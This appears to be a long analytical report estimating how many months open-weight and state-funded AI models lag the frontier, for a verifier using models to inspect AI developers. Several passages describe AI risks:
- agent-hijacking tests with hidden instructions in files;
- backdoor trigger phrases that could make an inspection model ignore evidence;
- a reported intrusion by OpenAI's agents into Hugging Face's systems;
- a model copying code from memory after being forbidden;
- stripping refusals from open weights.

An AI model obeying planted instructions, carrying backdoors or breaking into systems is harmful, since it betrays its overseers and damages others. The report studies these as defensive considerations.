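PortBench is the outlier. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, no better than V4 Pro had done two months earlier, and about half of Mythos Preview's 80.1%. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The lag on this skill was therefore longer than four months, but CAISI didn't publish PortBench scores for enough older models to determine how much longer.

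CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a special prompt that Z.ai supplies. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower, a bigger difference than the gap between the model and any closed model in the row. Inspectors could therefore lose more ability from careless setup of an open-weight model than from its lag behind the frontier.

CAISI also measured how well models resist agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the files a model reads. It ran the tests in a simulated office where models worked with emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. The tailored attacks are closer to what a cheating developer would prepare, but they covered only one attack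 goal and one kind of file, so they don't support an estimate of the lag in months.

### Short tasks and long ones

AISI compared the same two open-weight models with closed ones on cyber tasks of very different lengths. The 70 short tasks covered areas such as cryptography, web attacks and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt.

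GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty grades, so the four-month lag holds on harder tasks too, although eight expert tasks are too few to rule out a difference at that grade. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark reads AISI's chart as placing V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the lag five to eight months.

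For long tasks, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The one it describes, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was new.

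One explanation for the longer lag is that small weaknesses add up over many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%. The difference is hard to notice on a single step, but the first model would complete a 32-step task 72% of the time and the second 38%. The same would apply to an inspection in which each finding determines where to look next.

AISI's results only partly fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which looks more like a single obstacle it couldn't get past than accumulating errors. AISI says it cannot tell from the data whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long task. For a verifier, a stall caused by missing hacking skill is little evidence of how well the model would read training logs, but trouble sustaining long tasks would hurt any long investigation.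 AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

A study by Lyptus Research gives a figure between the two. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus used 291 tasks to measure the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail closed ones by about the same amount of time, so at any given date an open model could complete tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

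Lyptus also found that a larger token budget lets a model complete much longer tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. At the measured doubling rate, that gain equals about ten months of progress. This is encouraging for a verifier with a cheap model. A full run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at advertised prices, so V4-Pro could make about 70 attempts for the price of one Opus run.

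This will probably help less than the prices suggest, for two reasons. First, when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models, so the closed models had gained from the extra budget too. Second, repeated attempts help only where someone can tell a success from a failure, which is easy on a cyber range. In an inspection, a person can check a reported violation, but 70 runs without one do not establish that there was no violation.

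AISI's range of 4 to 7 months is an improvement on the lags of 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI had declined to predict how soon open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, but the next two open-weight releases provided a partial answer.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot announced the model. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs.

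Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives credit for each stage of an attack they complete. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models reached the last stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it for any.

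UK AISI and CAISI did not say how many months Kimi K3 lags behind the frontier. Their rating of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error. The zero score is still informative, because an average of Kimi K3's scores would have placed it part of the way to the frontier even though it showed no ability for one specific purpose.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model very good at finding and exploiting flaws. A two-week delay hardly matters to a verifier, but if open developers come to see their best models as dangerous, they could hold back weights for much longer, and each delay would add its length to a verifier's lag.

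Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag on cyber tasks disagree. CAISI assessed the model in September and estimated a lag of around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models on the Cyber ECI, the version of Epoch AI's index for cyber benchmarks.

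A difference of two or three months matters more than usual here because it determines whether an open model had caught up with the April jump. If GLM-5.3 was four months behind at its release, it matched the frontier of April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. If it was six or seven months behind, it matched the frontier of about February, when Opus 4.6 was the leading model.

Some evidence favours April. Anthropic ran its own tests of GLM-5.3, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In those tests, according to The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so it has a reason to stress how capable GLM-5.3 is, though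 no obvious commercial reason to say that a free model nearly equals its own.

Tests by the security firm Irregular suggest a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the most of any open-weight model Irregular had tested. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3. In a separate assessment with somewhat different tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios. GLM-5.3 may well have matched Mythos Preview at writing single exploits while remaining further behind at long attacks, which would repeat the pattern AISI found for GLM-5.2.

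The lag may lengthen again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, suggests that Chinese models' lag could grow from between three and six months to as much as nine, though the nine-month figure is a journalist's estimate and not a measurement. The article cites tighter American controls on rented chips and better defences against distillation.

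### Finding flaws in code

Most of the tests so far measure attack skills. Finding a flaw in someone else's code is closer to inspection. Open-weight models do better on that task, though the results are harder to trust.

Open models had their best result in a test by A Security, a small Israeli company, where they showed no lag. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes how the company built new web applications, which no model could have seen in training, planted 14 flaws in each and ran seven models three times. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once.

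The result is weaker than it looks. With 14 flaws per application, the difference between 93% and 86% is a single flaw. A Security left out Anthropic's models, and the OpenAI model it named, GPT-5.6 Sol, was no longer OpenAI's best. Most importantly, every model worked through the same list of 100 leads inside a system A Security had designed for the purpose, so the models had to follow up suspicions but not decide where to look. This task resembles the later part of an inspection, when people or a first filter have narrowed the file to a few hundred items.

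The firm Irregular tested the same skill by planting flaws in well-known open-source programs and asking GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed parts of the program from memory. A model that remembers the original can find the flaw by comparing the two versions, so its success may not show that it can find flaws in unfamiliar code. GLM-5.3 often wrote out code from memory even when Irregular forbade it.

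Scores on flaws planted in public code will overstate how well an inspector's model can check a developer's private training code, because the model has no remembered original to compare that code with. Irregular saw closed models use remembered originals too, so the effect on the lag is unclear, but the absolute scores of all these models should be adjusted downward. A verifier could supply the missing comparison by requiring developers to register each version of their code. Its model would then look for suspicious changes between versions, which is easier. GLM-5.3 is evidently good at a similar task. Epoch AI reported in October that the model worked out the flaws behind Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not reached users, and built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

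### The lags side by side

Each lag in the table runs from the release of the closed model that the open one matched. Where CAISI gave only scores, "more than" means the open model scored below Opus 4.6.

| Skill | Evaluator | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| All domains | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| Competition mathematics | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | too small to measure |
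| Science questions | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 4 or less |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | more than 4 |
| Cyber, all tests | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| Cyber, all tests | CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | about 4 |
| Cyber, all tests | Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Cyber, by length of task | Lyptus Research | open models in general | 5.7 |
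| Short cyber tasks | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Short cyber tasks | AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
| Simulated networks | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 |
| Simulated networks | AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | more than 7 |

Sorting transcripts resembles the short tasks. The model reads one item, decides whether it relates to attacks on networks, and moves on, so an early mistake doesn't affect later decisions. The science questions and AISI's 70 tasks are the nearest equivalents, and a verifier can plan on a lag of around four months.

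PortBench is probably the closest test to code review. A model must understand what a program does in every case to rewrite it correctly, including rare cases that only the hidden tests reveal. A reviewer looking for a setting that disables a safeguard in one training run out of forty needs the same thoroughness. PortBench also requires the model to write code, which a reviewer mostly does not, so some of the gap may be unrelated to reading code. Still, the test is private and two successive leading open models made no progress on it, so a verifier would be unwise to assume a lag of only four months in code review.

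Tracing one suspicious allocation of computing time through schedules, logs and messages resembles the simulated network tests. In both, the model has no list of leads and has to remember what it found hours earlier to choose its next step. The best available figure for the lag on such work is seven months, but the evidence is thin.

Inspectors who enforce a limit on cyber ability have to test the developer's model on attacks, so the exploit-writing results apply directly to them. A team that relied on Kimi K3 in July 2026 could not have counted on it to produce even one working solution at the hardest stage of ExploitBench. Without solutions written by human experts, the team could not have confirmed that its hardest tasks were solvable.

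Neither CAISI nor AISI tested whether a model can judge a safety report or notice that a log is missing. Both jobs depend on knowing what a complete and honest file would contain. Tests with a fixed answer key measure this knowledge poorly, so the lag for these jobs could be well outside the range in the table.

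## What state-funded developers have built

Governments could train a model themselves and give it to a verifier. So far, this has produced longer lags than downloading a company's model. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, which was probably two to three years behind the best closed models when it came out. The strongest model from a company with state support, South Korea's Motif 3, was about eight months behind. Free models from Chinese companies outscore both, and running one costs far less than training a new model. But a verifier that uses them depends on companies that have made no commitments to it.

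### Models that public institutions trained

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. The largest version has 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips of a public supercomputer. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this run needed about 6 × 10^24 operations.

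In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Federico Magnolfi estimates that Apertus was around two years behind the best American models at launch. He works for Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, so he has no obvious reason to understate its abilities, but his estimate is an expert's guess rather than a measurement. MMLU, an old public set of multiple-choice questions, provides a rough check. Apertus scores 65 to 68% on it, depending on who ran the test, while OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) lists 70% for GPT-3.5, which was almost three years old when Apertus appeared. This is only one test, and a saturated one, but it suggests that two years does not overstate the gap.

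Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tried Apertus in a search tool that answers citizens' questions about the city. It told Swissinfo that version 1.5, from July 2026, gave more useful answers and more readily indicated when it lacked information. The model still lagged on Liip's top priority, which is that the sources support every part of an answer. This would matter to inspectors too, since a claim about a developer's logs that the logs don't support may lead to a false accusation.

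Journalists at the Basel news outlet Bajour use Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians whose later actions contradict what they said, according to the announcement of Apertus 1.5 (CSCS, 2026). A verifier comparing a developer's declarations with its later conduct would be doing nearly the same task. CSCS is promoting its own project and gives no error rate. The example therefore shows that an old model can find some contradictions for people to check, but not how many it misses.

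The United Arab Emirates has a comparable developer, the Institute of Foundation Models at Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI. It released the 70-billion-parameter K2 Think V2 in January 2026 with the technology company G42 and the chipmaker Cerebras. Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* gives the model an estimated 11 on the Intelligence Index, above the median of 8 for open-weight models of similar size. Artificial Analysis has changed the tests in its index several times this year, so this score can't be compared with those of older closed models to calculate a lag. In September the institute released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters, which MBZUAI (2026) calls the largest fully open models ever. "Fully open" means that the training data and code are public as well as the weights.

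The EU-supported EuroLLM, which has 22 billion parameters, scores about 70% on MMLU, again level with GPT-3.5. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit with some federal support, scores between 80 and 86%, close to the 86% OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Olmo 3 reasons at length before it answers, so it is probably well ahead of GPT-4 at mathematics, and its MMLU score overstates how far it lags behind the frontier.

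According to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다*, a Korean report from August 2026, only American, Chinese and Korean models had scored above 40 on the Intelligence Index. Other national programmes, such as those of Spain, India and Japan, had therefore produced no model that scored above 40. At that time anyone could download a Chinese model that scored 53.

### South Korea's subsidised companies

South Korea runs a contest between companies and gives the contestants chips, data and money for recruitment. The contest began in June 2025. Its target is at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

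That target is much harder to meet than it sounds. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported early in 2026 that GPT-5.2 led with 51 points and that Gemini 3 Pro, which was only 23 days older, had 48, or 94% of the leader's score. A Korean model that met the target that month would have lagged the frontier by less than a month, which none of the open-weight developers achieved on any broad index.

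The four remaining teams published new models in July 2026. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that Motif 3 scored 47 points, Upstage's model 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG AI Research's 31. The best model in the world scored 63, so Motif 3 reached 75% of the leading score and the other three reached 49 to 59%.

According to Edaily, the July models were tested on version 4.1.1 of the index. The scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro come from version 4.0, so estimating the July models' lag requires assuming how the two versions compare. If both versions give roughly the same scores, Motif 3 was about level with Gemini 3 Pro and lagged by eight months. If the newer version is harder, Gemini 3 Pro would score lower on it and Motif 3's lag would be shorter.

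The other three are harder to date. The top score rose from 51 to 63 between January and August, or about 1.7 points a month. At that pace, Upstage's model, which scored ten points below Motif 3, was six months behind it, and LG's, sixteen points below, was more than nine months behind it. All three were therefore probably more than a year behind the frontier.

The ministry reported that the gap between its best contestant and the world's best model narrowed from 19 points in the first round to 16 in the second. That contestant was Motif, which the ministry eliminated in August. Without Motif, the gap is 26 points, or 21 counting Upstage's newer Solar Pro 4, which scored 42 points according to Money Today (2026). In October 2025, a Microsoft report put Korea's best model at the time about six months behind the frontier, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS: "Exaone 4.0 Just Six Months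 Behind GPT-5"*. The methods differ, but these results don't suggest that the teams still in the contest are catching up.

| Model | Date | Builder | Public support | Parameters | Training compute | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | September 2025 | Swiss universities and CSCS | State-trained | 70 billion | about 6 × 10^24 operations | 2 to 3 years |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | MBZUAI, with G42 and Cerebras | State-backed university | 70 billion | – | not datable |
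| Motif 3 | July 2026 | Motif Technologies | Company with subsidy | 314 billion | about $15 million of chip time | about 8 months |
| A.X K2 | July 2026 | SK Telecom | Company with subsidy | 692 billion | – | over a year |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | July 2026 | LG AI Research | Company with subsidy | 750 billion | – | over a year |
| Solar Open2 | July 2026 | Upstage | Company with subsidy | under 350 billion | – | over a year |

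The scores behind these averages vary widely by skill, as they did for the company models. According to OhmyNews, A.X K2 scored 97.1% on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, tying for the best result among the contestants. K-EXAONE 2.0 had the lowest overall score of the four but ranked ninth in the world on a test of how rarely a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know one. It might be useful to a verifier worried mainly about false accusations.

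### Why they fall short

Public institutions have much less computing power than companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of the total performance in a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The rest belongs to governments and universities in many countries, which divide it among many fields of science. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing power, and Swissinfo reports that not everyone there agrees with the allocation.

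Yet Motif had only 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together draw less than two megawatts. The American start-up Thinking Machines has signed a deal for more than a gigawatt, over 500 times as much, but its open-weight model Inkling scored well below Motif 3, as did Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including failed experiments, would cost about $15 million at current prices. If a B200 rents for $5 an hour, that would pay for 768 chips for a little over five months, about the time between Motif's entry into the contest and the release of Motif 3.

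The estimate leaves out salaries and data, and Motif could build on methods other developers had published. Even so, a shortage of chips is a poor explanation for a two-year lag, though it explains much better why nobody with 768 chips has matched the closed frontier.

Money is a similar constraint. The whole Korean contest has a state budget of about $350 million, which Kan and colleagues call a rounding error next to American developers' budgets. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the government now wants to spend ten times as much, 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), on a separate frontier programme due to begin in March 2027. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University says in the article that today's frontier and next year's are different, and the programme's planners haven't solved this problem, which defeated the first target.

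A small team can be enough. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) lists a core team of 17, all at the two universities, and Motif has fewer than 30 people. Recruiting experienced people may be the harder part. Korea offered each team about $1.4 million to hire from abroad, and only Upstage accepted.

The rules on data make Apertus somewhat less capable. Its makers use public data that comply with copyright and publish what they used, while closed developers can license private collections or leave their sources undisclosed. Apertus also lacks the customer feedback that closed developers have. But Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that since September users of Proton's AI assistant have been able to choose Apertus and donate their anonymised chats to the research team. A verifier could avoid the data rules by keeping its model private, but it would lose the trust that comes with published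 data.

The largest cause of the lag is probably that these programmes had other goals. Apertus was trained on data in more than 1,800 languages, with around 40% of it in languages other than English. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the CSCS announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". Its priorities are useful for some inspection work, since inspectors may well receive logs and messages in several languages. The canton of Ticino chose it to translate confidential administrative documents in-house.

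Korea did aim at the frontier, but its scoring also rewarded other things. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert opinion for 35 and user tests for 25. The Intelligence Index made up only 25 of the benchmark points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to about four. The experts also graded criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", which favour a large company. The ministry disqualified another team, Naver, under a rule on independence because it had used image and audio components from Alibaba's Qwen models, even though Naver said it could replace them.

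A verifier could run its own contest without most of these rules, so eight months seems a fairer guess than two years for a government that wanted only an inspection model. But Motif 3 may not be as good as its score. Users and experts both ranked it last. The user tests were not blind, so well-known brands may have had an advantage, but a model trained to do well on benchmarks would also combine a high score with low rankings.

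### What downloading costs instead

A verifier could already download, for free, a model that runs on a single data-centre chip and outscores every model in the Korean contest. On 17 August 2026, Willison noted an index score of 52 for this model, Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, and 53 for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Small models may be especially prone to do better on benchmarks than in practical work, but Qwen's score would have to be greatly inflated for it to be worse than the models from Upstage, SK Telecom or LG.

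Larger models need more hardware, though still not much by a government's standards. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers, using a compressed version that stores each parameter in one byte. Z.ai seems to do the same for its own customers, and CAISI found no sign that compression seriously harmed the model. In this version, the model's 753 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes. A server with eight H200 chips has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits on one server with room for the text it is reading.

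If such a chip rents for $4 an hour, running one server all year costs about $280,000. If each parameter again takes one byte, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need three such servers, at about $840,000 a year. Both amounts are small fractions of the $15 million for Motif 3, which covers only training.

Running the model would cost even less. AISI estimated that a long hacking run with GLM-5.2, using up to 100 million tokens, cost about $46. At 20,000 tokens per transcript, the eight inspectors' 100,000 transcripts might total two billion tokens, which would cost $920 to read at the same rate. The true cost would be a few times higher, because hosting companies charge less for text a model has already processed, and that is most of what it reads on a long run. It would still be less than one inspector's salary for the month.

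To keep developers' files confidential, a verifier would want machines in its own building or sealed hardware instead of ordinary rented servers. Either would cost more, but probably still less than training a model.

### What adaptation adds

A verifier can also continue a downloaded model's training on past cases and build better tools around it.

The makers of Apertus 1.5 improved the first version instead of training a new model from scratch, adding support for images and sound, better reasoning and better tool use. Artificialy saw significant improvements in translation and reasoning, and Liip found that the gap to commercial models had narrowed. But Artificialy still rates it below other open-weight models on tasks that take several independent steps. Further training evidently improves some of a model's abilities considerably without making it much more capable overall.

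Adaptation can also remove refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 declined most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten long exploit-writing tasks that stated no malicious purpose. Inspectors will sometimes need help with requests like those it declined. Anyone who holds a model's weights can use several methods to remove its refusals, and no provider can stop them.

Some of the gain comes from outside the model. Liip's tool gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population partly because its search software failed to fetch the latest source. An inspector's model, however capable, will make the same kind of mistake if it receives last year's register of training runs.

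Adaptation also takes time. If it takes two months, and the frontier gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the model falls another 2.3 points behind before it does any work. Adaptation is probably worth the delay for code review or tracing computing time, where the work is unusual and training examples from real cases are scarce elsewhere. For sorting transcripts, installing the newest model immediately may be better. A verifier can shorten the delay for each new model by keeping its training material ready.

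### If the releases stop

Developers publish model weights voluntarily, and Kan and colleagues point out that a company that does so today may stop and that licences are getting stricter. Moonshot already requires firms that earn more than $20 million a year from serving models to negotiate a separate agreement before they serve Kimi K3. That clause is unlikely to apply to a treaty body, but it might apply to a private auditor that sells access to its system.

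Blick argues that Switzerland should build its own AI, citing a case in June 2026 when American export controls cut off people who rented Claude. A verifier that had downloaded a model's weights could keep using them if new releases stopped, but it would gradually fall further behind the frontier. If it was six months behind when releases stopped, it would be eighteen months behind a year later. Six months after that, it would be about as far behind as Magnolfi thinks Apertus was at launch.

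That gives governments some time to respond. Motif joined the Korean contest early in 2026 and released its model by July. The parties to an agreement could pay a small developer to train a model every year or so, mainly to keep a team and its chips ready. This would cost little if computing costs were something like Motif's. The funding would have to be continuous, though, because a team that starts from nothing after the releases stop would need to find both staff and chips. Money alone doesn't remove the dependence on foreign chips. Korea can pay for data centres but can't make competitive AI chips of its own.

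A state programme that releases models slowly is a weaker fallback for a verifier. Apertus's first two versions came out ten months apart, and the team plans to release version 2.0 in early 2027. A verifier that relied on Apertus would fall most of a year further behind the frontier between releases.

### Using a rival's model

The best open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies. In September 2026 Kan and colleagues rated Motif 3 the best from outside China. It scored six index points below GLM-5.2, so a verifier that refused Chinese models would have been three to four months behind, at the pace the top score has risen this year. American inspectors might accept that lag. A Chinese government would be just as wary of using any American model.

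A model's makers could have trained it to behave differently when its input contains a certain phrase. If a verifier used a Chinese model with such a backdoor, a Chinese developer under inspection could put the phrase in its logs, and the model would ignore whatever came next. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but argues against a ban. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because the American models it tried first blocked its requests.

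A verifier that holds a model's weights can easily remove some of the danger. It can run the model on machines without a network connection, so the model can't send anything out. It can also train the model further, which may weaken a hidden behaviour. But it can't rule out a hidden behaviour by testing, because the trigger could be a ten-word phrase, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 of those. No method can yet reliably recover such a phrase from hundreds of billions of parameters.

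Fully open models offer more reassurance, because outsiders can examine the training data and code. AI Singapore, a national programme, chose Apertus as one basis for its own models partly because it could know exactly what data Apertus was trained on. A suspicious party could repeat the training and compare the results, though this would require another training run. For now, fully open models lag much further behind the frontier.

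Using several models of different origin is more practical, if the verifier combines them correctly. Suppose a Chinese, a Korean and an American model check the same file. If a finding needs a majority, the verifier ignores anything that only the strongest model detects, and so loses the benefit of having it. If a flag from any one model sends the file to a person, a cheater has to evade all three, and the group detects at least as much as its best member. But this also produces more false alarms. Three models that each wrongly flag one file in a thousand, on different files, together wrongly flag three in a thousand.

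Using several models protects less well against weaknesses they share than against planted weaknesses. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some may have distilled the same closed models, so a disguise that works on one model may work on all of them.

The verifier can also choose which model reads which developer's files. A Chinese company has a motive to hide violations by Chinese developers, but hardly any to hide those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Inspectors who distrust GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, could therefore still use it on American files. At worst, it would report a violation that didn't happen, and a person can check a reported violation against the logs much more easily than they can find one the model left out.

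## What a lag in months means in capability, counting unreleased models

The same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when the frontier moves quickly, so a verifier has to convert months into some measure of ability to see what its model can't do. It also has to count models that developers have built but not released, because it judges what developers have, not only what they sell.

### Task lengths and doubling times

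The easiest measure to picture is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is estimated. METR times paid professionals on most of the tasks, has the model try each task six times, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

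METR times people who have about as much background knowledge as a new hire. Inspectors reading a developer's code for the first time are in much the same position, so METR's measure suits them fairly well.

Time horizons have grown exponentially so far. If they double every d months, a model that lags by L months can complete tasks that are shorter than the frontier's by a factor of

2^(L/d).

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 7 months |
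|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 8 months | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 8.0 | 5.9 | 3.3 |

The seven-month doubling time comes from the original paper and covers the years since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth since then at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, on METR's larger set of tasks from January 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

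AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, replacing a November 2025 estimate of eight months. The newer figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time with up to 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Under the November estimate, frontier models can complete tasks 1.7 times as long as a verifier's model that lags by six months, and under the February estimate, 2.4 times as long.

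Four months seems the best figure for current software work, but it is hard to check for the newest models. In May 2026, on the day METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

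Errors in the human completion times can also distort the ratio between two models' horizons. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting them could lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. If a 30% correction applied only to the stronger model, a measured ratio of 4 would fall to 2.8. Errors that affect both models equally cancel out, and METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the horizons themselves.

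An inspector will want a model that succeeds more than half the time. METR found very similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability and expects the same at higher levels. The ratios should therefore roughly hold when more reliability is required, although the tasks would be much shorter.

### Odds of success and index points

On CAISI's scale, a model that scores g points higher than another has 10^(g/400) times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves 90% of tasks at a given difficulty, its odds are 9 to 1. Dividing by 14 gives V4 Pro odds of 0.64 to 1, or a success rate of 39%. On harder tasks, where GPT-5.5 solves half, V4 Pro would solve under 7%.

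The gap looks much smaller in actual test results. GPT-5.5 scored 79% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. From that score, the formula predicts 21% for V4 Pro, but CAISI measured 46%. This is probably mainly because the formula applies to tasks of equal difficulty, while a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves 99.9% of one half of a benchmark and 58% of the other. V4 Pro would then solve 98.6% and 9%. The overall scores would be 79% and 54%, even though V4 Pro fails almost all of the hard half. A verifier should therefore apply the conversion to one kind of task at a time, not to its whole caseload.

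On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a third measure, the frontier has recently gained 14 points a year. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of METR's task lengths, that rate means a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the other estimates. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, a frontier model's odds of success would be about 3 times those of a model a year behind. With ARC-AGI's slope, they would be about 19 times as high.

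The index also shows why a verifier that knows its gap in points should convert that to task length, rather than its lag in months. Open models' average lag in early 2026 was four months by Epoch AI's estimate, which means they could do tasks half as long as frontier models could, if task length doubles every four months. Their average gap was 8 points, which means tasks a third as long, at 5 points per doubling. The conversion from months assumes steady progress, but the frontier had moved unevenly. It also relies on Epoch AI's lenient rule for when an open model has caught up.

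### What the averages hide

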